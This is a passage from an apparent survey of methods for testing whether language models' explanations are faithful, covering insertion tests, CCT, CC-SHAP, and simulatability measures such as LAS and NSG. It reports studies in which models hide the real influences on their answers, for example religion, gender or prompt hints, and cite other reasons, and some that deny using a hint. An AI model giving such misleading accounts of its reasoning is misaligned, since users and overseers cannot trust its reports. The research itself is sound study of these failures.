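The researchers devised an automatic search for contradictions and tried it on the e-SNLI model that explains first and uses attention. The search keeps the premise fixed and looks for a new hypothesis:

1. Train a reverse model that reads a premise and an explanation and writes a hypothesis that could have led to that explanation.
2. Take one of the original model's explanations and list statements that contradict it.
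3. Give the reverse model each statement, together with the premise, to get new hypotheses.
4. Run the original model on these hypotheses and check whether any of its new explanations is on the list.

The researchers made the list by removing "not" from explanations or rewriting them in a sentence pattern typical of another label. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously", which explains a contradiction, became "Eat implies sleep", which follows a pattern for entailment. The reverse model usually generated a sensible hypothesis even when the altered explanation was ungrammatical.

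One premise described a man snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model predicted entailment, with the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For "The guy is outside", it predicted contradiction, with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside." This model derives its label from the explanation alone, so the false statement probably did lead to the wrong label. The explanation therefore seems to reflect the model's reasoning accurately, even though that reasoning was wrong.

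Starting from 9,824 test pairs, the search found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. The researchers checked 100 of them and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic. Applying that share to all 540 gives about 443 contradictions, a success rate of 4.51%. The researchers found none when they looked for contradictions by hand.

The sentence patterns have to be written separately for each dataset. *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with general rules and ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. The rules add or remove "not", swap an adjective or adverb for its opposite, or replace the last noun with an unrelated one, such as "human" with "plant". On a small version of WT5, the new search found contradictions for 12.88% of e-SNLI test pairs in 40 minutes. The older search found them for 2.19% and took ten days because it tried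 24 million statements instead of 88,000.

More convincing explanations were not always more consistent. On the common-sense questions in CoS-E, raters scored WT5's explanations at 0.55 out of 1 and those of Rajani and colleagues' older system at 0.43, but the search found contradictions for 0.95% of questions with WT5 and 0.42% with the older system. On e-SNLI, the better-rated of two models also had the lower contradiction rate. Adding relevant facts from ConceptNet to each input reduced contradictions for every model, but WT5's rate on e-SNLI fell only to 11.45%.

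A model's explanations can also be consistent but unfaithful. If Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it adds is always that it carries the 1, a search for inconsistent explanations won't reveal that it uses a different method.

Yeh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE*, looked for inconsistencies in explanations about photographs. They replaced words in the questions with near-synonyms, or used an image editor to remove objects that neither the question nor the answer referred to. A model answered that a skier was "wearing" goggles to protect her eyes, but when asked why she was "using" goggles, it answered, "to photograph because the woman is using a camera". In another case, the researchers removed a man in modern clothes from a colour photograph. The model still correctly said that the photograph was not old, but now explained, "It is in black and white."

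The tests covered only small models that were already old in 2025, and some of the edits changed the meaning of the question, such as replacing "event" with "invitational". The measure of damage also relied partly on word overlap with human explanations, a poor guide to quality.

One of their examples suggests a more direct test of faithfulness. The model said that a photograph did not show the ocean and cited a dog in the water. When the researchers removed the dog, the answer changed to "yes". The dog did affect the model's answer, so the explanation was faithful on this point. It was still a bad reason, and Yeh and colleagues treat the result as a sign of shallow understanding.

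### Adding a word

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that inserts a word or short phrase into a model's input. If the model's answer changes, the insertion influenced it, so the explanation of the new answer should mention the inserted text. The test counts the explanation as unfaithful if it leaves that text out.

In one case, the premise described a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra, and the hypothesis was "A tall person in a suit." The model chose "neutral", with the explanation that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction". This label is correct because the suit is black, but the explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour.

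To find influential words, the researchers trained a second language model to fill gaps in a sentence with words that fit a chosen label. They also tried random adjectives and adverbs. With each method, they tried four words in each of four positions. They tested four versions of a T5 model. The versions differed in whether one network or two produced the answer and explanation, and in whether the network wrote the explanation to fit a given answer.

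| Dataset | Omitted the insertion, among cases where the answer changed | Omitted the insertion, among all test cases |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE (which of two sentences defies common sense) | 74–84% | 43–52% |

The ranges cover the four versions, none of which was consistently more faithful than the others.

Atanasova and colleagues warn that these figures do not estimate how often explanations are unfaithful in general, because they searched for failures and would have found more by trying more words. An inserted word may also affect the prediction indirectly, by drawing the model's attention to another part of the sentence. An explanation that cites that part would then be partly right. The researchers expect such cases to be rare but did not check.

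Their second test turns the explanation into a new input. In one case, a model chose "neutral" and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers then gave it the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat", and it chose "entailment", so the stated reason was not enough to produce the original answer. The test found unfaithful explanations for 8–10% of the test pairs in e-SNLI and 23–40% in ComVE, although the researchers could build new inputs for fewer than half of the e-SNLI pairs.

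### Influences that models leave out

Changing the input can also uncover influences that matter more than the word "blue". Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave early evidence of this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they put solved multiple-choice questions in the prompt and reordered the options so that the correct answer was always "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer. Either change could sway the model's answer to a new question, while its chain of thought justified that answer on other grounds. They also asked ambiguous questions about two people and added weak evidence about each. The models could choose according to a social bias and then cite the weak evidence as their reason.

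*Unfaithful explanations in chain of thought prompting*, a post about these results, says that they do not fully condemn the chain of thought, because the researchers had not tried very hard to encourage faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognise a pattern such as "always (A)", and so should not be expected to report it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. That may be true if the steps it mentions contributed to the answer, but readers still get no warning about the hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which models trained to reason at length used a hint but stated that they saw none.

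Turpin and colleagues had to think of each bias before they could test for it. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had a language model suggest the biases. They studied three tasks: choosing job candidates to interview, approving loans and admitting students. For each task, the language model read 30 applications and listed features that might affect the decision. It then wrote two versions of many applications, one that emphasised the feature and one that removed or reversed it. The effect of a feature is

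Δ = p₊ − p₋,

where p₊ and p₋ are the shares of applications accepted in the two versions.

Rewording an application can change a decision by chance, but chance should change about as many decisions in each direction. The researchers therefore tested whether more decisions changed in one direction than the other. They counted a feature as an unmentioned bias if this difference was statistically significant and the model cited the feature in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

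They found at least one unmentioned bias in each of the seven models they tested, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minority applicants. They also found biases that earlier studies had not looked for. For example, two of Google's Gemma models approved more loans when the application was written in a formal tone.

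Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, treating the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem. It approved the other, with the explanation that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

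That low rate is partly misleading. The reported significance level (p ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁷) implies that about 350 decisions changed, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If the 130 were chance effects of rewording, about 130 of the 220 probably were too, so religion decided only about 90 cases. A faithful model would not have cited religion in the rest. But Claude cited it in only about 43 cases, so its explanations omitted religion for at least half of the decisions that religion probably determined.

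Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' backgrounds much more often than the other models did. It mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. As a result, the researchers found no unmentioned biases in Grok's admissions decisions, although they note that the underlying biases were still there. Their method also counts a feature as mentioned when the model dismisses it. In loan decisions, Grok called demographic details "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If such a detail did affect the decision, the denial would be false, which is worse than an omission, but the method would not flag it.

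The researchers also tested their method on a model that they had instructed to be biased. The method caught 85% of the biases that the model had been told to hide, and never flagged one that the model stated openly. The method relies on a separate language model to suggest possible biases, so it cannot find one that this second model doesn't suggest.

### Why counting mentions misleads

A model could pass Atanasova and colleagues' insertion test every time by repeating its whole input as the explanation. A useful test must therefore also penalise explanations for including words that did not affect the prediction.

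In 2024, Siegel and colleagues proposed the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) for this purpose. It measures the correlation between how much each insertion shifts the model's answer and whether the explanation mentions it. The shift is

½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

where P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities that the model gives answer y before and after the insertion. If the insertion has no effect, the shift is 0, and if it moves all the probability to other answers, the shift is 1.

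*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which adding one word greatly changed a model's prediction. In the premise, an older man was sweeping the ground while another person entered a building, and the hypothesis was that the older man was outdoors. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8%, a shift of 0.94. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and it did not mention the colour.

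Probabilities are not available for many commercial models, so the researchers introduced a simpler version, the phi-CCT, which records only whether each insertion changed the answer. The phi-CCT is the correlation between that and whether the explanation mentioned the insertion. Because it needs only text, developers can also use it as a training reward.

Suppose that researchers make 100 insertions, with these invented results:

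| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Did not change the answer | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

The phi-CCT multiplies the two counts where the explanation was right, subtracts the product of the two counts where it was wrong, and divides by the square root of the product of the four totals:

φ = (12 × 64 − 8 × 16) / √(20 × 80 × 28 × 72) = 640 / 1,796 ≈ 0.36.

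A score of 1 means that the model mentioned exactly the influential words, and 0 means that whether it mentioned a word was unrelated to the word's influence. This model mentioned 60% of the influential words and 20% of the others, so its explanations give some information about which words were influential.

If the model had mentioned all 100 words, it would have scored 100% on the insertion test instead of 60%, but its phi-CCT would have been undefined because the numerator and denominator would both be zero. If it had mentioned words at random, its expected phi-CCT would have been about zero. Siegel and colleagues prove that a model can get a positive phi-CCT only by luck if its mentions are statistically unrelated to influence.

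However, the phi-CCT also depends on how many insertions change the answer. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 insertions do, and the model again mentions 60% of the influential words and 20% of the others. Its behaviour is the same, but the phi-CCT falls to 0.14. In practice, few random insertions change an answer. On ComVE, only 1.4% changed Qwen's. When so few do, short explanations score better, because unnecessary mentions lower the score more than omissions.

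The researchers' other new measure, F-AUROC, avoids this problem. They ask a model for explanations of five lengths. For each length, they plot the share of influential words that the explanations mention against the share of other words they mention, and they measure the area under the curve. The score runs from 0.5, for mentions that carry no information, to 1. With only one length, the invented model would score (0.6 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.7 in both examples.

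### Whether larger models are more faithful

Siegel and colleagues applied these measures to 75 models from 13 families, ranging from 500 million to 72 billion parameters. They evaluated 20,000 insertions on each of three datasets. Within each family, larger models were generally more faithful, and faithfulness rose with accuracy on every measure. F-AUROC was the measure most closely related to accuracy.

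This seems to conflict with Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models' answers depend less on their written reasoning, but that study did not measure whether the reasoning was accurate. Parcalabescu and Frank found no clear relation between size and consistency, but they tested only 11 models, on 100 examples per task.

The trend may not hold when a model reaches its answer in a way people would disapprove of. Siegel and colleagues tested common-sense tasks, where a capable model may use the same reasons a person would. Training also teaches the model to write what people find plausible, so its explanation could be accurate even if it had not observed its own reasoning. If the model had used reasons people would disapprove of, writing what they find plausible would not produce an accurate explanation.

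The tests are also crude. They insert only single adjectives and adverbs, and they search the explanation for the same word, so a synonym counts as an omission. "The colour is irrelevant" would count as a mention of colour. The tests do not check whether the explanation describes the influence correctly. The Normalized Simulatability Gain addresses this gap by testing whether explanations help an observer predict the model's answers.

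### Changing whole concepts

A single inserted adjective is rarely like the factors people worry about, such as an applicant's gender, so *Walk the Talk?* changes whole concepts instead. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender. Whichever candidate it chose, they cited the candidates' traits and skills, and often their ages.

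To apply this on a larger scale, the researchers had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question to remove or change one concept at a time. They collected 50 responses to each version. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation, across its concepts, between how much each concept affects the answers and how often the explanations cite it.

| Model | Questions about social bias | Medical exam questions |
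|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

GPT-3.5, the weakest model, scored highest on both sets, contrary to the trend Siegel and colleagues reported. But each set had only 30 questions, and the 90% intervals overlap widely. For the social questions, they were 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o.

The method also shows what the explanations leave out. One question described a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asked who was generally incompetent. All three models almost always declined to choose, and the two GPT models cited the ambiguity of the question. When the researchers removed the wealth information, however, both GPT models often picked the man asking for help, though the question was no less ambiguous. The researchers suggest that safety training had taught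 the models to avoid judging people by social identity, and that their explanations concealed this. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help, who was now rich, but it still did not mention wealth.

GPT-3.5's explanations more often left out the influence of social bias, while GPT-4o's more often left out the influence of safety training. Leaving out social bias is arguably more harmful, so GPT-3.5's omissions may be more dangerous even though it scored better.

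In one medical question, the models had to choose a long-term treatment for a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food and fluids. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude's explanations never cited it and always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. A doctor who read these explanations would have checked evidence that had little effect on the answer.

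The method works less well for closely related concepts because it changes concepts one at a time. It also depends on GPT-4o, which sometimes made mistakes when rewriting the questions.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests measure only self-consistency applies to all of these. The two researchers ran eight existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks to see whether the tests agreed, and the results varied widely. On e-SNLI, between 1% and 65% of Llama 2 7B's explanations passed, depending on the test. The much weaker GPT-2 passed some tests nearly every time and others almost never, because it hardly reacted to the edits.

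Some of this disagreement is expected, because several of the tests measure whether the answer depends on the chain of thought, while others measure whether an explanation mentions something that influenced the answer. Still, the results mean that no single pass rate can represent a model's faithfulness.

Their alternative, CC-SHAP, compares how a model uses its input when it answers and when it explains. It has three steps:

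1. Use Shapley values to estimate how much each input word contributed to the answer, and scale the contributions so that their absolute values add up to 1.
2. Do the same for every word of the explanation, and average the results.
3. Compare the two lists of contributions, a and e, by their cosine similarity, (a · e) / (|a| |e|), which runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant, and postcode contributes 0.7 to the decision, income 0.2 and debts 0.1. When the model writes its explanation, the contributions are 0.1 for postcode, 0.2 for income and 0.7 for debts. The cosine similarity between the two lists is 0.18 / 0.54 ≈ 0.33, compared with 1 for identical lists.

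Most of the scores Parcalabescu and Frank report are between −0.2 and 0.2, so the models used their inputs quite differently for the two tasks. Models trained for chat usually scored higher than their base versions. Of the existing tests, the insertion test agreed most closely with CC-SHAP.

CC-SHAP needs no edited inputs and comes closer to the model's internal processing, but Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that it too measures only self-consistency. It also doesn't assess the explanation's meaning. If the bank's model relied on the postcode but wrote, "The postcode played no part in this decision", the word "postcode" in the input might contribute heavily to both the decision and that sentence, and CC-SHAP could give the false statement a high score. A low score doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is unfaithful either, since writing a clear sentence may require different parts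 of the input from making a decision.

Parcalabescu and Frank thought that Siegel and colleagues' original CCT avoided one weakness of earlier tests by using the model's probabilities rather than only its final answers. Siegel and colleagues later found that the phi-CCT, which doesn't use probabilities, accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT scores, compared with 9% for the original insertion test. Most of the CCT's improvement therefore came from penalising needless mentions.

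The broader objection matters less when a test finds a fault. GPT-3.5's choice of nurse depended on gender, but its explanations did not mention gender. Those explanations would mislead an employer regardless of which computations produced them. Passing a test is weaker evidence, because untested factors may also influence the model.

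## Simulatability: predicting the model from its explanations

A test that inserts a word checks whether an explanation mentions one influence, which researchers had to choose in advance. Simulatability is a broader standard that measures how well an observer, a person or another model, can predict a model's outputs. By this standard, an explanation is good if observers who read it predict the outputs better than observers who don't.

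Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and explains that the applicant's debts are more than half of their income. A reader would expect it to refuse a similar applicant with the same debts. If it approves that applicant, the explanation gave a false or incomplete account of how the model decides.

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) argue in *ALMANACS* that a fully faithful explanation of all a model's behaviour would let an observer predict what the model does on new inputs. Accurate prediction is therefore necessary for such an explanation but not sufficient, because a mistaken account, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it adds, can still predict the right answers.

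Simulatability differs from plausibility because an explanation can give a bad reason and still help a reader predict the model's behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose stated rule is to refuse only requests that contain the word "bomb". This is a poor policy, but if the model does follow it, a reader can predict when the model will refuse too much or too little.

Mentioning a factor is different from helping an observer predict the model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* notes that a chain of thought may contain enough detail for an observer to reproduce the answer and still omit a hint in the prompt. Conversely, a bank's model could produce the explanation "postcode was a factor" without any indication of which postcodes count against an applicant. This explanation would pass a test that checks for the word "postcode", but would hardly help anyone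 predict the next decision.

### Explanations that give away the answer

In the simplest test, an observer sees the input and the explanation and predicts the model's answer. An explanation can pass just by restating the answer, which Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They estimate that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI leak the label. Leakage makes the observer's accuracy a poor measure of what else the explanation contains, though they don't consider leakage itself a fault.

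Their leakage-adjusted score (LAS) takes four steps:

1. An observer predicts the model's answer from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both.
2. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, the case goes into the leaking group. Otherwise it goes into the non-leaking group.
3. Within each group, the researchers subtract the observer's accuracy with the input alone from its accuracy with both.
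4. They average the two results, giving each group equal weight: LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁).

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 100%, while the other 20 lower accuracy from 60% to 50%. The average gain across all 100 is 22 points, but the LAS is (30 − 10) / 2 = 10.

Hase and colleagues used one T5 model as the observer and others to answer and explain. The scores are in percentage points.

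| Source of the explanations | Observer's accuracy, e-SNLI | LAS, e-SNLI | Observer's accuracy, CoS-E | LAS, CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 4.3 | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| One model, explaining a given answer | 99.97% | 4.3 | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| One model, explaining without seeing the answer | 93.7% | −15.8 | 81.1% | −7.1 |
| Two models, explanation first | 93.9% | 0.6 | 82.2% | 3.8 |
| Two models, with an explanation for every possible answer | 99.8% | 6.7 | 88.5% | 10.3 |

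On CoS-E, the explanations that gave the observer its highest accuracy had a negative LAS. The best model scores came from a design that generates an explanation for every possible answer and then uses a classifier to choose between them. Those explanations can be generated without any information about why the classifier will prefer one, so a high score is weak evidence of faithfulness.

The correction is also incomplete, because explanations in the leaking group still get credit for any improvement that comes from stating the answer. The equal weighting only stops a large leaking group from dominating the score.

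To check the automatic observer, three of the researchers did its task themselves on 600 cases. Their judgements of leakage agreed fairly well with the observer's (a rank correlation of 0.53), but their case-by-case LAS scores agreed less (0.29). Crowd workers' ratings of the explanations did not correlate with LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone revealed the answer, so an explanation may seem plausible partly because it states its conclusion clearly.

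### Predicting answers to other questions

Leakage matters less if the observer must predict the answer to a different question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The precision of an explanation is the share of such predictions that match the model's actual answers, excluding questions to which the explanation is irrelevant.

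In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it was not. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it misled the reader about how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

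On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. Precision was similar whether the model explained before or after answering. When the researchers made a model defend an answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure can detect at least this kind of rationalisation.

The correlation between precision and plausibility was close to zero (0.012), while different raters' plausibility scores correlated at 0.388. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to please human raters may not make their explanations more precise.

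Mayne and colleagues object that some counterfactual questions mainly test world knowledge. Their example comes from the prompt that Chen and colleagues used to have language models write such questions. In it, a model says that a bee hummingbird weighs about 2 grams and a pea about 1 gram, so the bird could not balance a scale with a pea on it. The new question is whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it. To predict the model's answer, an observer has to know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs. A model that thought a bill weighed 3 grams would answer "no" while applying the same reasoning it had described.

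Mills and colleagues had noticed a related problem. A calculus textbook would help an observer predict the answers of a model that usually gets calculus right, but it would reveal nothing about the model. They therefore used questions with no objective answer, such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. GPT-4 was the observer and read explanations for ten similar questions before each prediction. Averaged over 12 topics, it predicted no better with any kind of explanation, including the models' own, than with none. The two models they tested were small, with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

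### Normalized Simulatability Gain

In a study presented at ICML in 2026, Mayne and colleagues compared predictions made with and without explanations, as Hase and colleagues had done, but for counterfactual questions. They took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven tabular datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and traffic dilemmas. In most pairs, the two questions described real cases that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. Using real cases avoided impossible combinations, such as a patient in their thirties who had gone through menopause after 40.

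A model answered the first question and explained its answer. An observer then saw both questions and the first answer, and predicted the model's second answer, once without the explanation and once with it. Five language models served as observers, and the researchers averaged their results.

If observers are already accurate without explanations, there is little room for improvement. The Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) therefore divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

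NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors on balance. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means the explanations made predictions worse.

All 18 models had a positive NSG overall, from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows seven of them.

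| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Larger models did not always score higher. NSG rose with every increase in size in the Qwen family, but Gemma's highest score came from a 4-billion-parameter model, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 (33.8%). Letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer made no clear difference. For the Qwen models, explanations written for users helped observers more than the raw chains of thought, which were about five times as long.

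NSG varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for the traffic dilemmas, where all four Gemma models scored below zero. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on these dilemmas, so observers would have predicted it better without its explanations.

Other researchers have begun to use the measure. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) applied it to the chains of thought of two Qwen 3 models. The models' scores were 30% and 33% before training for more efficient reasoning, and between 23% and 33% after various forms of that training.

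### A model's own explanation against another's

Any sensible explanation might help an observer predict the model, even one unrelated to the model's reasons. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations | Advantage |
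|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

Self-explanations did better in every family, even when the other explanations came from stronger models. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her short time at the company, and Claude's on her low pay for her age and education. In the second question, she had a postgraduate degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's second answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

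The researchers take the advantage as evidence of privileged access, which experiments on models' activations have also examined. But the advantage is a small part of the total gain, because the substitute explanations produced between 88% and 95% of it, even though their writers had no access to the model. Models may use similar criteria, in which case an outsider's explanation would often be accurate. Much of the gain could also come from something that any explanation of the same answer provides.

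### Explanations that misled every observer

Mayne and colleagues also counted the cases in which all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. Across the ten models they list, this happened with roughly 5–15% of explanations. The rate was 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. The count includes cases the observers would have got wrong without the explanation, so the explanation didn't necessarily cause every error.

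In one of these cases, a self-driving car with failed brakes could continue into a barrier, killing its four male passengers, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Its stated principle applied equally to both versions, but both choices killed the men and spared the women. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same choices, also after citing a principle against taking active measures.

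Such concealed biases did not account for most of the failures. In the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. In one of the exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a high income for a white woman who had never married. Its explanation cited mainly her job as an executive and did not mention race or marital status, but it predicted a low income for a Black, divorced woman with the same job.

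Chance may also explain some failures, because each model answered each question only once. The researchers ran two models repeatedly to find the NSG of an imaginary observer who always knew the model's most common answer. This observer's NSG was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The models' actual scores were about 35%, so most of the shortfall had causes other than chance.

### Why older tests may lose their signal

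Many earlier tests plant a misleading hint and check whether the explanation acknowledges its influence, or look for errors in the model's reasoning. Mayne and colleagues argue that these tests become less informative as models improve. If a model ignores the hint, there is no influence to report, so the test can't show whether its explanations are faithful. Their own test doesn't depend on the model making such mistakes, because even a perfect model should change its answer when a relevant fact changes. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

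The argument is convincing for planted hints and random words, which seldom change a capable model's answers, but weaker for tests that change meaningful details. Arcuschin and colleagues varied details such as an applicant's religion and found biases in GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 that the models did not mention.

Simulatability could also become uninformative, because a strong observer can predict a strong model's answers to questions with a known answer by solving them itself. The datasets in this study largely avoid this problem because their descriptions rarely determine the answer. No model averaged more than 67.5% correct on the six datasets with right answers. Even so, the two strongest observers gained less from explanations. Their results work out to an NSG of 23–24%, compared with 33–36% for the other three, though they cover fewer predictions.

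### What a correct prediction leaves open

The main tests on new questions all had two possible answers. A correct prediction is harder to define for longer outputs. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model's explanation that a news summary should include the key event. From this, a reader can predict that the model's summary of an article on the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but can't predict the summary's wording.

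A two-way choice also hides uncertainty. In another traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 said it had picked an option arbitrarily. If that was true, the explanation was faithful and no observer could have predicted the next answer reliably. The researchers would have had to ask the same question many times to check whether the choice was arbitrary.

The observers in Mayne and colleagues' study were all language models, and people may gain much less from explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of 14 correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

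Strong language models doing the same task gained about 15 points, and weak ones about 31. The models could decline to guess, so part of their gain may have come from guessing more often. On the questions that both models and people judged, their predictions matched only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises a further problem, that language-model observers can bypass the explanations altogether.

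Explanations can also improve predictions without identifying what caused the model's answer. Mayne and colleagues found that when the model's answer had stayed the same, observers without explanations wrongly predicted a change in 17–39% of cases. Explanations reduced this to 12–20%. They may have helped simply because a list of several reasons makes an answer seem firm, even if the model used none of them.

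A stated reason may also be a proxy for the real one. Suppose a bank's model refuses applicants from certain postcodes but cites their low savings, and most people in those postcodes do have low savings. Observers who trust the explanation will usually predict the model's decisions correctly. Changing one or two features at a time, as Mayne and colleagues did, can reveal that the stated reason is not the real one, but only if some pairs of applications differ in postcode and have the same savings.

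## Designing and training models for faithful explanations

Researchers have tried two ways to make explanations more faithful. One is to design the model so that its decision and explanation depend on the same information, or so that the decision depends on the explanation. The other is to let the model generate explanations freely and reward it when they correctly identify what influenced its answer.

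### Looking at the same part of the road

Kim and colleagues' self-driving system has two networks. A controller predicts the car's acceleration and change of course from dashcam video, and a generator writes a sentence about what the car is doing and why.

The controller divides each video frame into 240 regions and represents each region i by a list of numbers xᵢ. It gives every region an attention weight αᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and works from the weighted sum

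y = Σ αᵢ xᵢ.

A region with a weight of zero contributes nothing to this sum.

Kim and colleagues linked the generator to the controller in two ways. In strong alignment, the generator receives the controller's own weighted sums. In weak alignment, it computes its own attention weights, and training penalises it for departing from the controller's. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of weights differs from another:

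L = λ Σ αᶜₜᵢ (log αᶜₜᵢ − log αᵍₜᵢ).

Here αᶜₜᵢ and αᵍₜᵢ are the controller's and the generator's weights for region i of frame t, the sum runs over all regions and frames, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the controller gives a traffic light a weight of 0.9 and the pavement 0.1. If the generator gives each 0.5, the sum for that frame is about 0.37. If it gives the light 0.8 and the pavement 0.2, the sum falls to about 0.04.

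For comparison, the researchers trained a generator without the penalty and called its sentences rationalisations. They scored all three versions by word overlap with human explanations (CIDEr) and had three judges rate 250 explanations from each.

| Version | CIDEr | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | 62.0 | 64.0% |
| Strong alignment | 66.1 | 62.4% |
| Weak alignment | 69.5 | 66.0% |

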